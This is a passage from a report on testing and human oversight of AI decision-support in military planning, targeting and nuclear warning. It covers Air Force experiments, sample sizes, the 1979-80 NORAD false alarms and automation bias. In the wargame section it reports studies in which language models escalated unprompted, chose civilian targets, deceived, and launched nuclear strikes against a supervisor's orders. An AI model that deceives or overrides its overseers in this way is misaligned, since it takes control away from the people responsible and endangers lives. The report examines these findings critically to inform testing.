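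Somebody had to choose the figure of 10. Some officers would reject such a trade-off and prefer a rule that the software never recommends firing at a track unless the chance that it is hostile reaches a set minimum. Either method rests on a judgement about values that measurements of accuracy cannot settle. The people who approve the system should see the damage scale and the weights, and testers should vary each number to find out which changes reverse the order.

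Tests should also cover what happens when programs disagree. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School study of automated aids for air and missile defence, warns that when two aids disagree, one may choose the wrong action and let a threat through.

Whole plans are harder to score than two tracks. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model extracts tasks from written orders, other models build a map of the enemy, and software generates several courses of action. The system then simulates a battle to compare the plans on their chance of success, expected damage and reliability. The designers, from South Korea's defence ministry, a university and a defence research agency, want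 the system to explain each result and show in which phase of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage.

Their map uses solid lines for enemy units that sensors have observed and dashed lines for units whose position the software has inferred from enemy doctrine. The scores should also reflect this distinction, because a plan that looks good only if the inferred units are where the software put them is much riskier than its percentage suggests. According to the paper, the same AI model could also generate both the enemy's plans and the friendly ones. This would save work, but a friendly plan might then win the simulation because both sides share the same mistaken assumption. An assessor could ask experienced officers to write some of the enemy plans by hand and check whether the friendly plans still rank in the same order.

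### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best-documented public tests of machine-generated plans are three US Air Force experiments from 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force said that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did. The second and third experiments produced more detail and more disagreement.

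In DASH-2, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. They watched crews work without machine help and designed the tools around what they saw. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools. The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), says the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds with accuracy "on par with human performance".

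Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. That is a 400-fold difference in speed, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A person who doesn't know that sensor could easily approve the plan.

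The two accounts may both be true, because people also write plans that would fail. If a third of each group's plans were unworkable, the two groups would be equally accurate and Claude's warning would still be right. The accounts do not give the human crews' error rate in DASH-2, so readers can't check this.

The models can also produce more plans than officers have time to check. Henley reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, the rate for one algorithm, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check them all. In practice the crew would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the share of good plans among the top three matters far more than the share among all 300.

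Henley also says a single adjustment to that algorithm would have raised validity from 70 to more than 90 per cent. This is encouraging but hypothetical. Developers who know which problems a tool got wrong can often find a fix for them, but only testing the fix on new problems can show whether it works generally.

DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to generate options, and 48 per cent of those options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems could generate options in under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent on the same measure.

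Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. The people also worked without their usual classified networks and data.

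So a well-prepared tool beat people who were working on unfamiliar problems. The result matters because wars also bring unfamiliar problems, but an enemy won't provide an organised briefing pack. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people's typical performance. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. The simulation couldn't fully include weather either, so human organisers announced effects such as closed airfields. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence of whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described.

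Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit can carry out. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which may be the fairest description of their use so far. A follow-up experiment could give experienced crews familiar problems and messy data, and have judges score the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

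### Testing for unlawful recommendations

A workable plan can still be illegal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how often three general-purpose language models chose civilian targets in a simulated air conflict. Each model completed 30 runs, playing all six countries for 14 turns per run. It chose from 30 actions, including diplomacy and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. A power station counted as dual-use, and a hospital or refugee camp as civilian.

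| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

The strikes came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 chose about 27, all in five runs, and LLaMA-3.1 chose about 104 in 20 runs, so both averaged about five per run. The models differed mainly in how often a run included any of these strikes. Estimated casualties per strike on dual-use and civilian targets also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns of a run to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing a model one question at a time could miss both patterns.

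The study is weak evidence about military software. Newer models have replaced all three, and the developers had not adapted any of them for military planning. The models acted as governments rather than advising a commander. The list of possible targets also included "refugee camp", which a real planning tool can leave out. Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. The figures are also imprecise because each model had only 30 runs. Gemini-2.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent.

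The method is more useful than the figures. A force can list the targets that its planning software must never propose, run the software through long scenarios many times, and count the runs in which it proposes one. The force should repeat this test for each language model it considers, because in Drinkall's results the choice of model affected civilian strikes more than the region did.

### How many trials are enough

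A recommendation depends on a chain of steps, so it can be much less reliable than any one of them. In a range test, for example, the software has to detect a truck, label it, match it to a radar track, look up nearby friendly troops and rank the options. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5).

Errors often aren't independent. If fog causes every mistake, all five steps may fail together, and the chain could be right as much as 95 per cent of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same case, the chain would be right 75 per cent of the time. The only way to find the actual rate is to test the whole chain on the same cases. At the 97 per cent rate from DASH-3, thirteen independent steps would all succeed about 67 per cent of the time, unless people caught some of the errors along the way.

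Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. Suppose the range office wants to show that the model mistakes a school bus for a launcher less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of no mistakes in n independent trials would be 0.99^n. This falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials, so about 300 trials without a mistake support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. If the model makes one mistake, the office needs about 470 trials. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

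These numbers apply to each condition separately. Four kinds of weather, three viewing angles and two kinds of terrain make 24 combinations, so testing each one 300 times takes 7,200 trials. If the office spreads 300 trials over all 24, it has about 12 for each. After 12 trials in snow without a failure, the failure rate there could still be as high as 22 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent, or testers will claim far more certainty than they have. Three hundred frames from one film of one bus are closer to a single trial than to 300. In Drinkall's simulations, each run should count as one trial, because a run with one civilian strike tends to have others.

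Few forces can run the full grid of tests for every function. They can use most of their trials for mistakes that would kill people and conditions they expect to meet, and accept rougher estimates for the rest. The software should show on screen what has not been tested at all, so that an officer who sees a 90 per cent figure also sees "not tested in snow" and has a reason to ask for another source.

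### What an update does to old results

When developers retrain a model, the old test results describe a program that is no longer in use. The new version may be better overall and worse in one condition, as in this invented test:

| Test images | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in clear weather | 820 | 870 |
| 100 in snow | 80 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 930 |

A supplier could truthfully announce that overall accuracy had improved from 90 to 93 per cent, even if a unit in the mountains now received a quarter fewer correct labels than before.

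Updating a model can also change the results of software that nobody has changed. If the new model gives a 55 per cent chance that track B is hostile where the old one gave 50, the interceptor in the earlier example goes to the other track, even though the ranking program is the same. The test after an update therefore has to include everything that uses the model's output.

Forces need to keep updating their models. The models of early 2022 needed retraining before they were much use in Ukraine, and a force that waited for 7,200 new trials would have spent months without the retrained versions. Completing 7,200 trials within one of Scarlet Dragon's 90-day development cycles would mean running 80 a day. A practical compromise is to require every new version to pass a smaller, fixed set of cases before release, then run the longer tests while a few units use it under closer supervision. The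 old version should stay available in case the new one fails.

Testers should keep the images in the fixed set to themselves and replace some of them regularly. If developers see the set often enough, they will adjust the model until it passes, and the score will stop predicting performance on new images. Every recommendation should also carry the version number of each model behind it, so that people can tell which test results apply.

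Replacing a supplier's language model, as the Pentagon set out to do with Claude in 2026, is a much larger change than retraining it. Testers have to evaluate the new model's summaries, planning suggestions and handling of legal limits from scratch.

### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major systems under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would report on whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff from 94 to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

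The services have their own test agencies, so testing continues even with a smaller central office. But those agencies report to the leaders of the service that wants the system, and AI needs retesting after every significant update, whereas a new artillery shell mostly needs testing only once. The cuts to the central office came about nine months before Feinberg ordered Maven's wider adoption.

Manson told Bateman that the Pentagon's push for faster adoption comes with a requirement for testing, and that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't. Much of that detail could help an enemy, so a full public report is unlikely. The office could still give Congress the results for each condition in a classified annex, and publish the number of trials, the date and the model version for each function.

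## Passing recommendations between the front line and strategic command

Tests can measure how often a model is right when it reports 60 per cent confidence, but they can't determine what a commander should do at that level. A patrol might reasonably take cover, but a national leader could not reasonably start a war. In a unified network, the patrol, the national leader and every headquarters in between may receive the same score from the same software.

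### How advice changes on the way up, down and across

The uncertainty in a recommendation tends to get lost as it moves up the chain of command, because each headquarters shortens what it passes on. Suppose ten units each report a possible missile launcher, and each report has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The brigade's summary lists "ten launchers", and the corps then tells the capital that the enemy has deployed a missile battalion. If the errors are independent, about six of the ten launchers are real, and the chance that all ten are real is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. "Probably between four and eight launchers" would have been almost as short and far more accurate. If the ten units share a recognition model that mistakes one kind of lorry for a launcher, there may be no launchers at all. The staff in the capital are furthest from the original film and most likely to read ten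 launchers as a change in the enemy's intentions.

In the other direction, senior commanders can now see single engagements as they happen. Osborn (2026) interviewed Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division for *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*. Rangel described a shared data layer open to every level of command, which gives the commander "the rawest, most up-to-date data". His account is of his own project and includes no test results. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the reduction in sensor-to-shooter time, from minutes to milliseconds in one place and from minutes to seconds in another.

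A general with this view can stop a strike because a convoy the gun crew doesn't know about is on the same road. He can also choose the crew's targets himself, the interference Smith and Atwell warned about. A sergeant who can see that the "launcher" is a crane may hesitate to contradict him, and other crews may start waiting for approval that no rule requires. A sensible rule would let senior staff watch and stop any engagement but require them to order one through the units in between, so that someone with local knowledge still reads the order.

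When recommendations pass between headquarters at the same level, the danger is that several headquarters agree without having checked independently. Suppose three of them review a wrong recommendation, and each would miss the error 20 per cent of the time if it worked from its own sources. All three would then miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same software and evidence, that figure could be close to 20 per cent, making three approvals little more reliable than one. Wood and colleagues list framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented affects what people choose, among the problems of decision-support software. If the headquarters share a shortlist, an option that the software left out will be missing from all their discussions.

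Forming independent views takes time and staff, and headquarters that do so will sometimes disagree when there is no time to resolve it. A compromise that takes little extra work is for one headquarters to write down its own assessment before it opens the shared recommendation. That headquarters should also know where any higher-level warning came from. Otherwise, a front-line report can raise the national warning level, and the raised level can then be treated as evidence for that same report, so the same information is counted twice.

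### One score and two decisions

The right response to a probability depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Call the probability that a threat is real p, the cost of a false alarm C and the cost of a miss M. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the threat is false. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p > C / (C + M)

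Suppose a radar track has a 60 per cent chance of being a missile from a neighbouring country. The commander of the base in its path can send everyone to the shelters. A false alarm would waste an hour, which we score as a harm of 1, while ignoring a real missile would score 9. Leaders in the capital are deciding whether to strike back. Attacking a neighbour that had fired nothing could start a war, which scores 99, while waiting a few minutes to see whether anything lands scores 1.

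| Decision | False alarm (C) | Miss (M) | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at 60% | Expected cost of waiting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the base to its shelters | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Strike the neighbour | 99 | 1 | 99% | 39.6 | 0.6 |

The base should act and the capital should wait, and neither needs to doubt the other's data. Suppose the shared display shows every track above 50 per cent in red. If users learn that red means "act", the colour will mislead the capital. If the designers raise the threshold for red to 99 per cent to suit the capital, people at the base will not take shelter when they should. The network should send the percentage, and each headquarters should set its own colours for each decision. Even one headquarters may need several sets of colours, because a very low percentage is enough to justify a telephone call from leaders in the capital to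 the neighbour.

The formula looks more exact than it is. Somebody has to choose the ratio of C to M, though not their absolute values. The 60 per cent also has to be calibrated, which becomes very hard near a threshold of 99 per cent. For a nuclear attack, there are no real cases to calibrate against.

The threshold can also fall for reasons unrelated to the software. If leaders believe that waiting would let the enemy destroy their missiles on the ground, the harm they assign to a miss might rise from 1 to 99. The threshold for striking then drops to 50 per cent, and the same score of 60 is now above it. Forces that can survive a first attack let leaders wait, which may protect against a false warning better than a more accurate model would.

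### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The United States has already used a network in which one centre processed warnings for all of strategic command. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed data from missile-warning satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts. These included Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre.

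According to GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), someone inadvertently fed test data into the live warning computers on 9 November 1979, which then reported a mass attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Jimmy Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), explains how officers discovered the error. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Some of their data reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD, so officers there noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. An emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

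By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the warning, along with the aircraft from which a president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though Carter was not on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The archive, which publishes declassified documents, adds that the test software had entered the live display "inexplicably" and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

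The second case began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Two senators investigated it, and their report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*) describes how SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles too. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off before the alert ended.

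NORAD's analysis had been correct throughout, but the equipment that turned it into messages for the other command posts was faulty. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June, while they were running the system to find the fault, the error recurred, and bomber crews started their engines a second time.

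### Why the separate sensor checks mattered

In June the data was almost obviously false, because the command posts were shown different numbers of missiles and the numbers changed without any sensible pattern. In November the simulated attack looked realistic, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that it did not seem to be a local glitch because it appeared at more than one command post. Comparing displays with another headquarters would have made the staff more confident in the false picture, which only the direct sensor data could contradict.

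As in the November case, a mistake in a modern shared layer would probably show every level the same plausible but false picture. Direct access to sensor data gave only partial protection in 1979. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four main command posts, while data from every other sensor reached the other posts only through NORAD. An assessor can map the same connections in a new network and check which sensors each headquarters could still read if the shared software were wrong.

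NORAD's repairs also translate fairly directly:

| What NORAD or SAC changed | What a command network could do |
|---|---|
| Line checks no longer use the format of an attack warning | Give exercise data a format that live software rejects |
| A display at NORAD shows what other command posts receive | Show the sender each summary as the recipient will see it |
| A $16 million test centre runs separately from the live computers | Test new models on a separate copy of the network |
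| SAC's duty officer usually compares direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers | Give each level at least one feed that bypasses the shared layer |

People disagree about how dangerous the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the US was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people judged the data correctly and because starting engines did not commit anyone to an attack. GAO officials testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thought the outcome could have been worse if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

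The senators' figures partly support the calmer view. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. The senators count four that went on to a conference of senior commanders (GAO lists five, including 6 June) and none that reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. Minor precautions had a lower threshold than major ones. But the senators also asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had arrived first. Officers searching for a faulty chip may dismiss a true warning.

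The November record is also contradictory. Brown told Carter that commanders had ordered no increased alert for nuclear forces, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. A later National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown was defending his own department to the president, so his account deserves some caution.

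Even the date of the best-known story is uncertain. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. The archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely because the recorded start of that month's alarm fits the time of the call.

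### Linking the network to nuclear command

The plans for CJADC2 include nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists five lines of effort in the strategy for its predecessor, JADC2, the fourth of which is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the wider network. Integration could mean sharing a communications link or a map, or sharing software that ranks options. It does not necessarily mean that AI would advise on using nuclear weapons.

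The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is harder to do for informing than for executing, because even a summary or a ranked list influences the decision. An officer who reads a machine's summary and passes it on is in the loop, but may be unable to tell whether the summary is true.

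There is a reasonable case for some connection between the front line and strategic command. A conventional strike could hit a radar or satellite that an opponent also uses to watch for nuclear attack, and the officers planning the strike need to know that. A president in a crisis would also want to know what conventional forces are doing before deciding what an opponent's alert means. If the networks were separate, staff officers might have to pass this information on by telephone.

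NORAD's experience is a reason not to run everything on the same software. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD should use the standard computers and programs of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, the unified network of its day, which were not designed to process warnings in real time. GAO found that NORAD had to defer 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. Adapting the standard software also cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources. GAO recommended that NORAD choose its own computers but keep them able to exchange data with the worldwide system. It attributed the false warnings to procedures and software design, not to the standard computers.

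Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is happening should not also choose the response, since both decisions would fall in a period of extreme pressure and involve different considerations. They found nobody who disagreed, but almost no formal study of the matter. A recommendation layer that identifies an attack and ranks the responses in one window combines the two responsibilities. Its builders could require a named officer to finalize and sign the assessment before the software displays any options.

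Faster advice may also remove the time officers need to find errors. According to the archive's summary, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that US safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when planners adopted the option of launching before an incoming attack arrived, because leaders then needed less confirmation that the attack was real. In the threshold formula, such planning increases the loss from waiting. Rivals also watch each other, and in 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start their own. An unnamed defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

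Each side could promise to keep software out of its nuclear decisions, but neither could easily check whether the other had kept its promise. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under that treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no instrument can show whether a general's recommendation originally came from a language model.

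### AI agents from the campaign plan to the strike

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The project therefore covers both the operational level, where staffs plan a campaign over weeks or months, and single strikes.

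The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Early uses include military decision-making and "predictive targeting". *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders structured options within seconds. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. The CDAO describes a phased approach that begins with an agent framework, so coverage of the full range from campaign to strike is still only planned.

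Cameron Stanley said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", and the Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. These promises are clearest for the last step, the decision to strike a particular target. Suppose an agent helps to write a campaign plan that gives priority to fuel depots, and other agents then search for depots and rank them. A person approves each strike, but the people approving strikes do not decide whether to attack fuel at all. If the priority was a mistake, approving each strike carefully will not correct it. The plan needs its own approval, with the rejected alternatives on record, before any agent turns it into targets.

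Such limits may also change. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command, which is building agents to defend and attack computer networks, said in October that all their work still has a human in the loop. In the same talk, covered in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he described giving agents more independence as they prove reliable. He was discussing cyber work, not strikes. Increasing independence this way is a sensible way to introduce a tool, provided that good performance on one kind of task isn't taken as evidence of good performance on another.

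The main argument for the plan is competition. In the January memo, Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. An opponent who plans in minutes could exploit a staff that needs a day, and Hegseth may well be right about sorting supply requests or warning a base. But the memo doesn't estimate either risk, and it applies the same judgement to every level of command. The harms from delay and from imperfect alignment are in effect M and C in the threshold formula, and their ratio is very different for a warning siren and a decision to widen a war.

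Hegseth also ordered that the military be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and support rapid updates across all levels. If every headquarters receives a new model in the same week, any new errors it makes will affect all of them at once. Keeping one level on the previous version for a month would let staff compare the two. The memo lists testing and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. A commander who wants such a delay may therefore have to defend it.

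A more technical objection is that agents may receive tasks too computationally complex for current language models. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, made this argument in 2025. Defense One (2026) explains that he relies on a theorem in computer science and on the fact that these models use the same mechanical procedure for hard and easy tasks. Some problems need more steps than a fixed procedure allows, so a model may give an answer without having done the calculation. The objection is weaker where an agent can pass the calculation to ordinary software, such as a flight-routing program. An assessor can check the agent's log to see whether it did so.

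### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can test a model's strategic advice against a series of real nuclear crises, so researchers test models in games. An early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five general-purpose models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. According to Fujimoto and Benz, each model played the military and foreign-policy leaders of a country and could choose actions ranging from trade talks and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences, and play continued from there.

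All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and it was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, in some cases a nuclear attack. These rare choices matter most in a system that advises strategic command. A short test would probably miss a model that chooses a nuclear attack in only one game out of 100.

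Those models are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later ones, including GPT-4o and two models that reason at length before they answer, o1 and o3-mini. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some engaged in catastrophic behaviour and deception without being asked to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. An instruction not to escalate is therefore poor protection by itself, whereas an agent without access to a system cannot use it, whatever the agent decides.

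Drinkall's simulations of strikes on civilian targets also showed harm rising over the course of a run. Drinkall distinguishes three roles for such models: a chatbot that advises, software that proposes plans but cannot carry them out, and an agent that acts alone. The models in these games are closest to the agent, because they choose for a whole country. MSS officially fills the first two roles. An adviser with the same tendencies could do less damage because a person can refuse its advice, but it could still fill the shortlist with aggressive options.

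The studies show that a model can escalate without being told to, which is enough to justify testing a military version before anyone relies on it. Their percentages are useless as forecasts, however, because games differ from deployments, as critics usually object. The models have only the information the researchers give them, their choices kill no one, and some options may have been included to see whether any player would take them. Armed forces would adapt a model and set rules for its use. Without officers playing the same scenarios, the studies also cannot show whether models escalate more than people do.

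The objection is weaker where the military use is itself a wargame. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft that is meant to use language models to draft operations plans and then play them out in automated wargames. The project was due to start at the Indo-Pacific and European commands and later spread to all combatant commands. Errors in its wargames would carry over into real plans. If the model that plays the enemy escalates too readily, a cautious plan will look weak, and planners may prefer to strike early. If it gives in too readily, a reckless plan will look safe.

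As with other simulated battles, officers who know the enemy country should play its side in some of the games. The commander should also see the full range of outcomes, because an average would hide the one run in a hundred that ended in a nuclear exchange.

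## Keeping human approval a real check

Palantir and the Pentagon both describe human approval as the safeguard in AI-assisted targeting. But approval can stop a mistake only if the approver has the means to find it. Suppose the software on the training range recommends firing at the old truck, which the range office has since towed away, and an officer must approve the request.

The person approving a strike needs time to look beyond the recommendation. She needs information that the software did not supply, such as a new picture or a call to a guard, because rereading the record will only repeat the software's mistake. She also needs the authority to refuse, and her refusal must stop the request until someone answers her objection. Refusing must not damage her career or her standing with the people who wanted the strike.

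None of these makes up for the lack of another. Even with an hour to check, she will still approve the wrong record if she has no new picture. A new picture might be blurred and show what could be a car park, yet she may still approve the target if her commander asks every morning who is holding up the list.

Refusing a target can carry an informal penalty. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a target will probably hear about it the same day, but may never find out about a wrong approval. Over a few weeks, this can teach reviewers to approve. A supervisor can check how often each reviewer refuses, but no refusals in 1,000 targets may mean either that the list was excellent or that nobody was checking it.

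### The pace of the war with Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. Klare reports that on 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, or about 342 a day. Harper quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, citing the same total as an example of "using AI at scale".

A thousand targets struck in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each, because review happens before the strike and many people can do it at the same time. Former officials told Albergotti that Central Command had compiled its list over decades, that military lawyers scrutinised it, and that reviewers would have looked at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They were describing normal practice, so this is weak evidence of what reviewers did in February.

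To work out review time, one needs the number of reviewers, their hours and the number of candidates, including those they rejected. None of these accounts gives those figures. As an illustration, 20 staff who each work 36 hours have 720 hours between them, or about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
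| 20 staff work 36 hours each | 43 |
| They work 24 hours each, in two 12-hour shifts | 29 |
| They work 36 hours each but reject half of 2,000 candidates | 22 |
| They work 36 hours each, and three people review every target | 14 |

The first row assumes 36 hours of work in two days, which is generous because it leaves 12 hours for sleep and everything else. Forty-three minutes is probably enough to compare a recent image with an old one and search a public map, but may not be enough to request a drone flight and wait for the footage.

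Reviewers should also spend more time on some targets than on others. If 900 of the 1,000 are isolated radars and bunkers that take 20 minutes each to review, the staff have more than four hours for each of the other 100, which might be buildings close to homes.

Software can add candidate targets faster than a headquarters can add reviewers. Albergotti says the more immediate worry is whether reviewers can keep up, or will give in to pressure to approve targets without vetting them properly. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, feared approval could become "a mere formality". These are plausible concerns from people who know the field, but they are not measurements of how the reviewers performed.

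### Three reviewers, one record

Reviewers who share their evidence can make the same mistakes, as can headquarters that share theirs. Suppose 20 records in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and three reviewers each check every record and catch 80 per cent of the errors. If the reviews are independent, the average number of wrong records left is 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16, and about 85 in 100 such lists would have no errors left.

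If all three reviewers rely on the same record and so miss the same errors, four wrong records remain. The second and third reviewers use two-thirds of the available time and find nothing new. A similar problem may explain why repeated reviews left the Minab entry unchanged.

A fourth reviewer who works from a new image and catches only half of those four would leave two on average. A headquarters with limited time should therefore seek new evidence before it adds another signature. The approval form should also record what each person looked at, because signatures alone don't show whether the reviewers all relied on the same evidence.

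### How often people follow wrong advice

Reviewers may also share a habit of trusting the software. Researchers study this automation bias together with its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Either tendency can lead to deaths. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, fired on an airliner although their system's data showed it climbing. Training that only makes people more suspicious could therefore replace one error with the other.

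In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Japan. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

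In a survey of 9,000 people, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also mattered. The over-reliance among people with a little knowledge and experience is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course is enough, although the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. The result for the most experienced group is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly. Most of that group had reported contact with AI without showing that they understood it.

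In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Of the 529 cadets invited in May 2025, 236 took part, for a small amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten trials with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The main results come from the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

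| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all AI trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all AI trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

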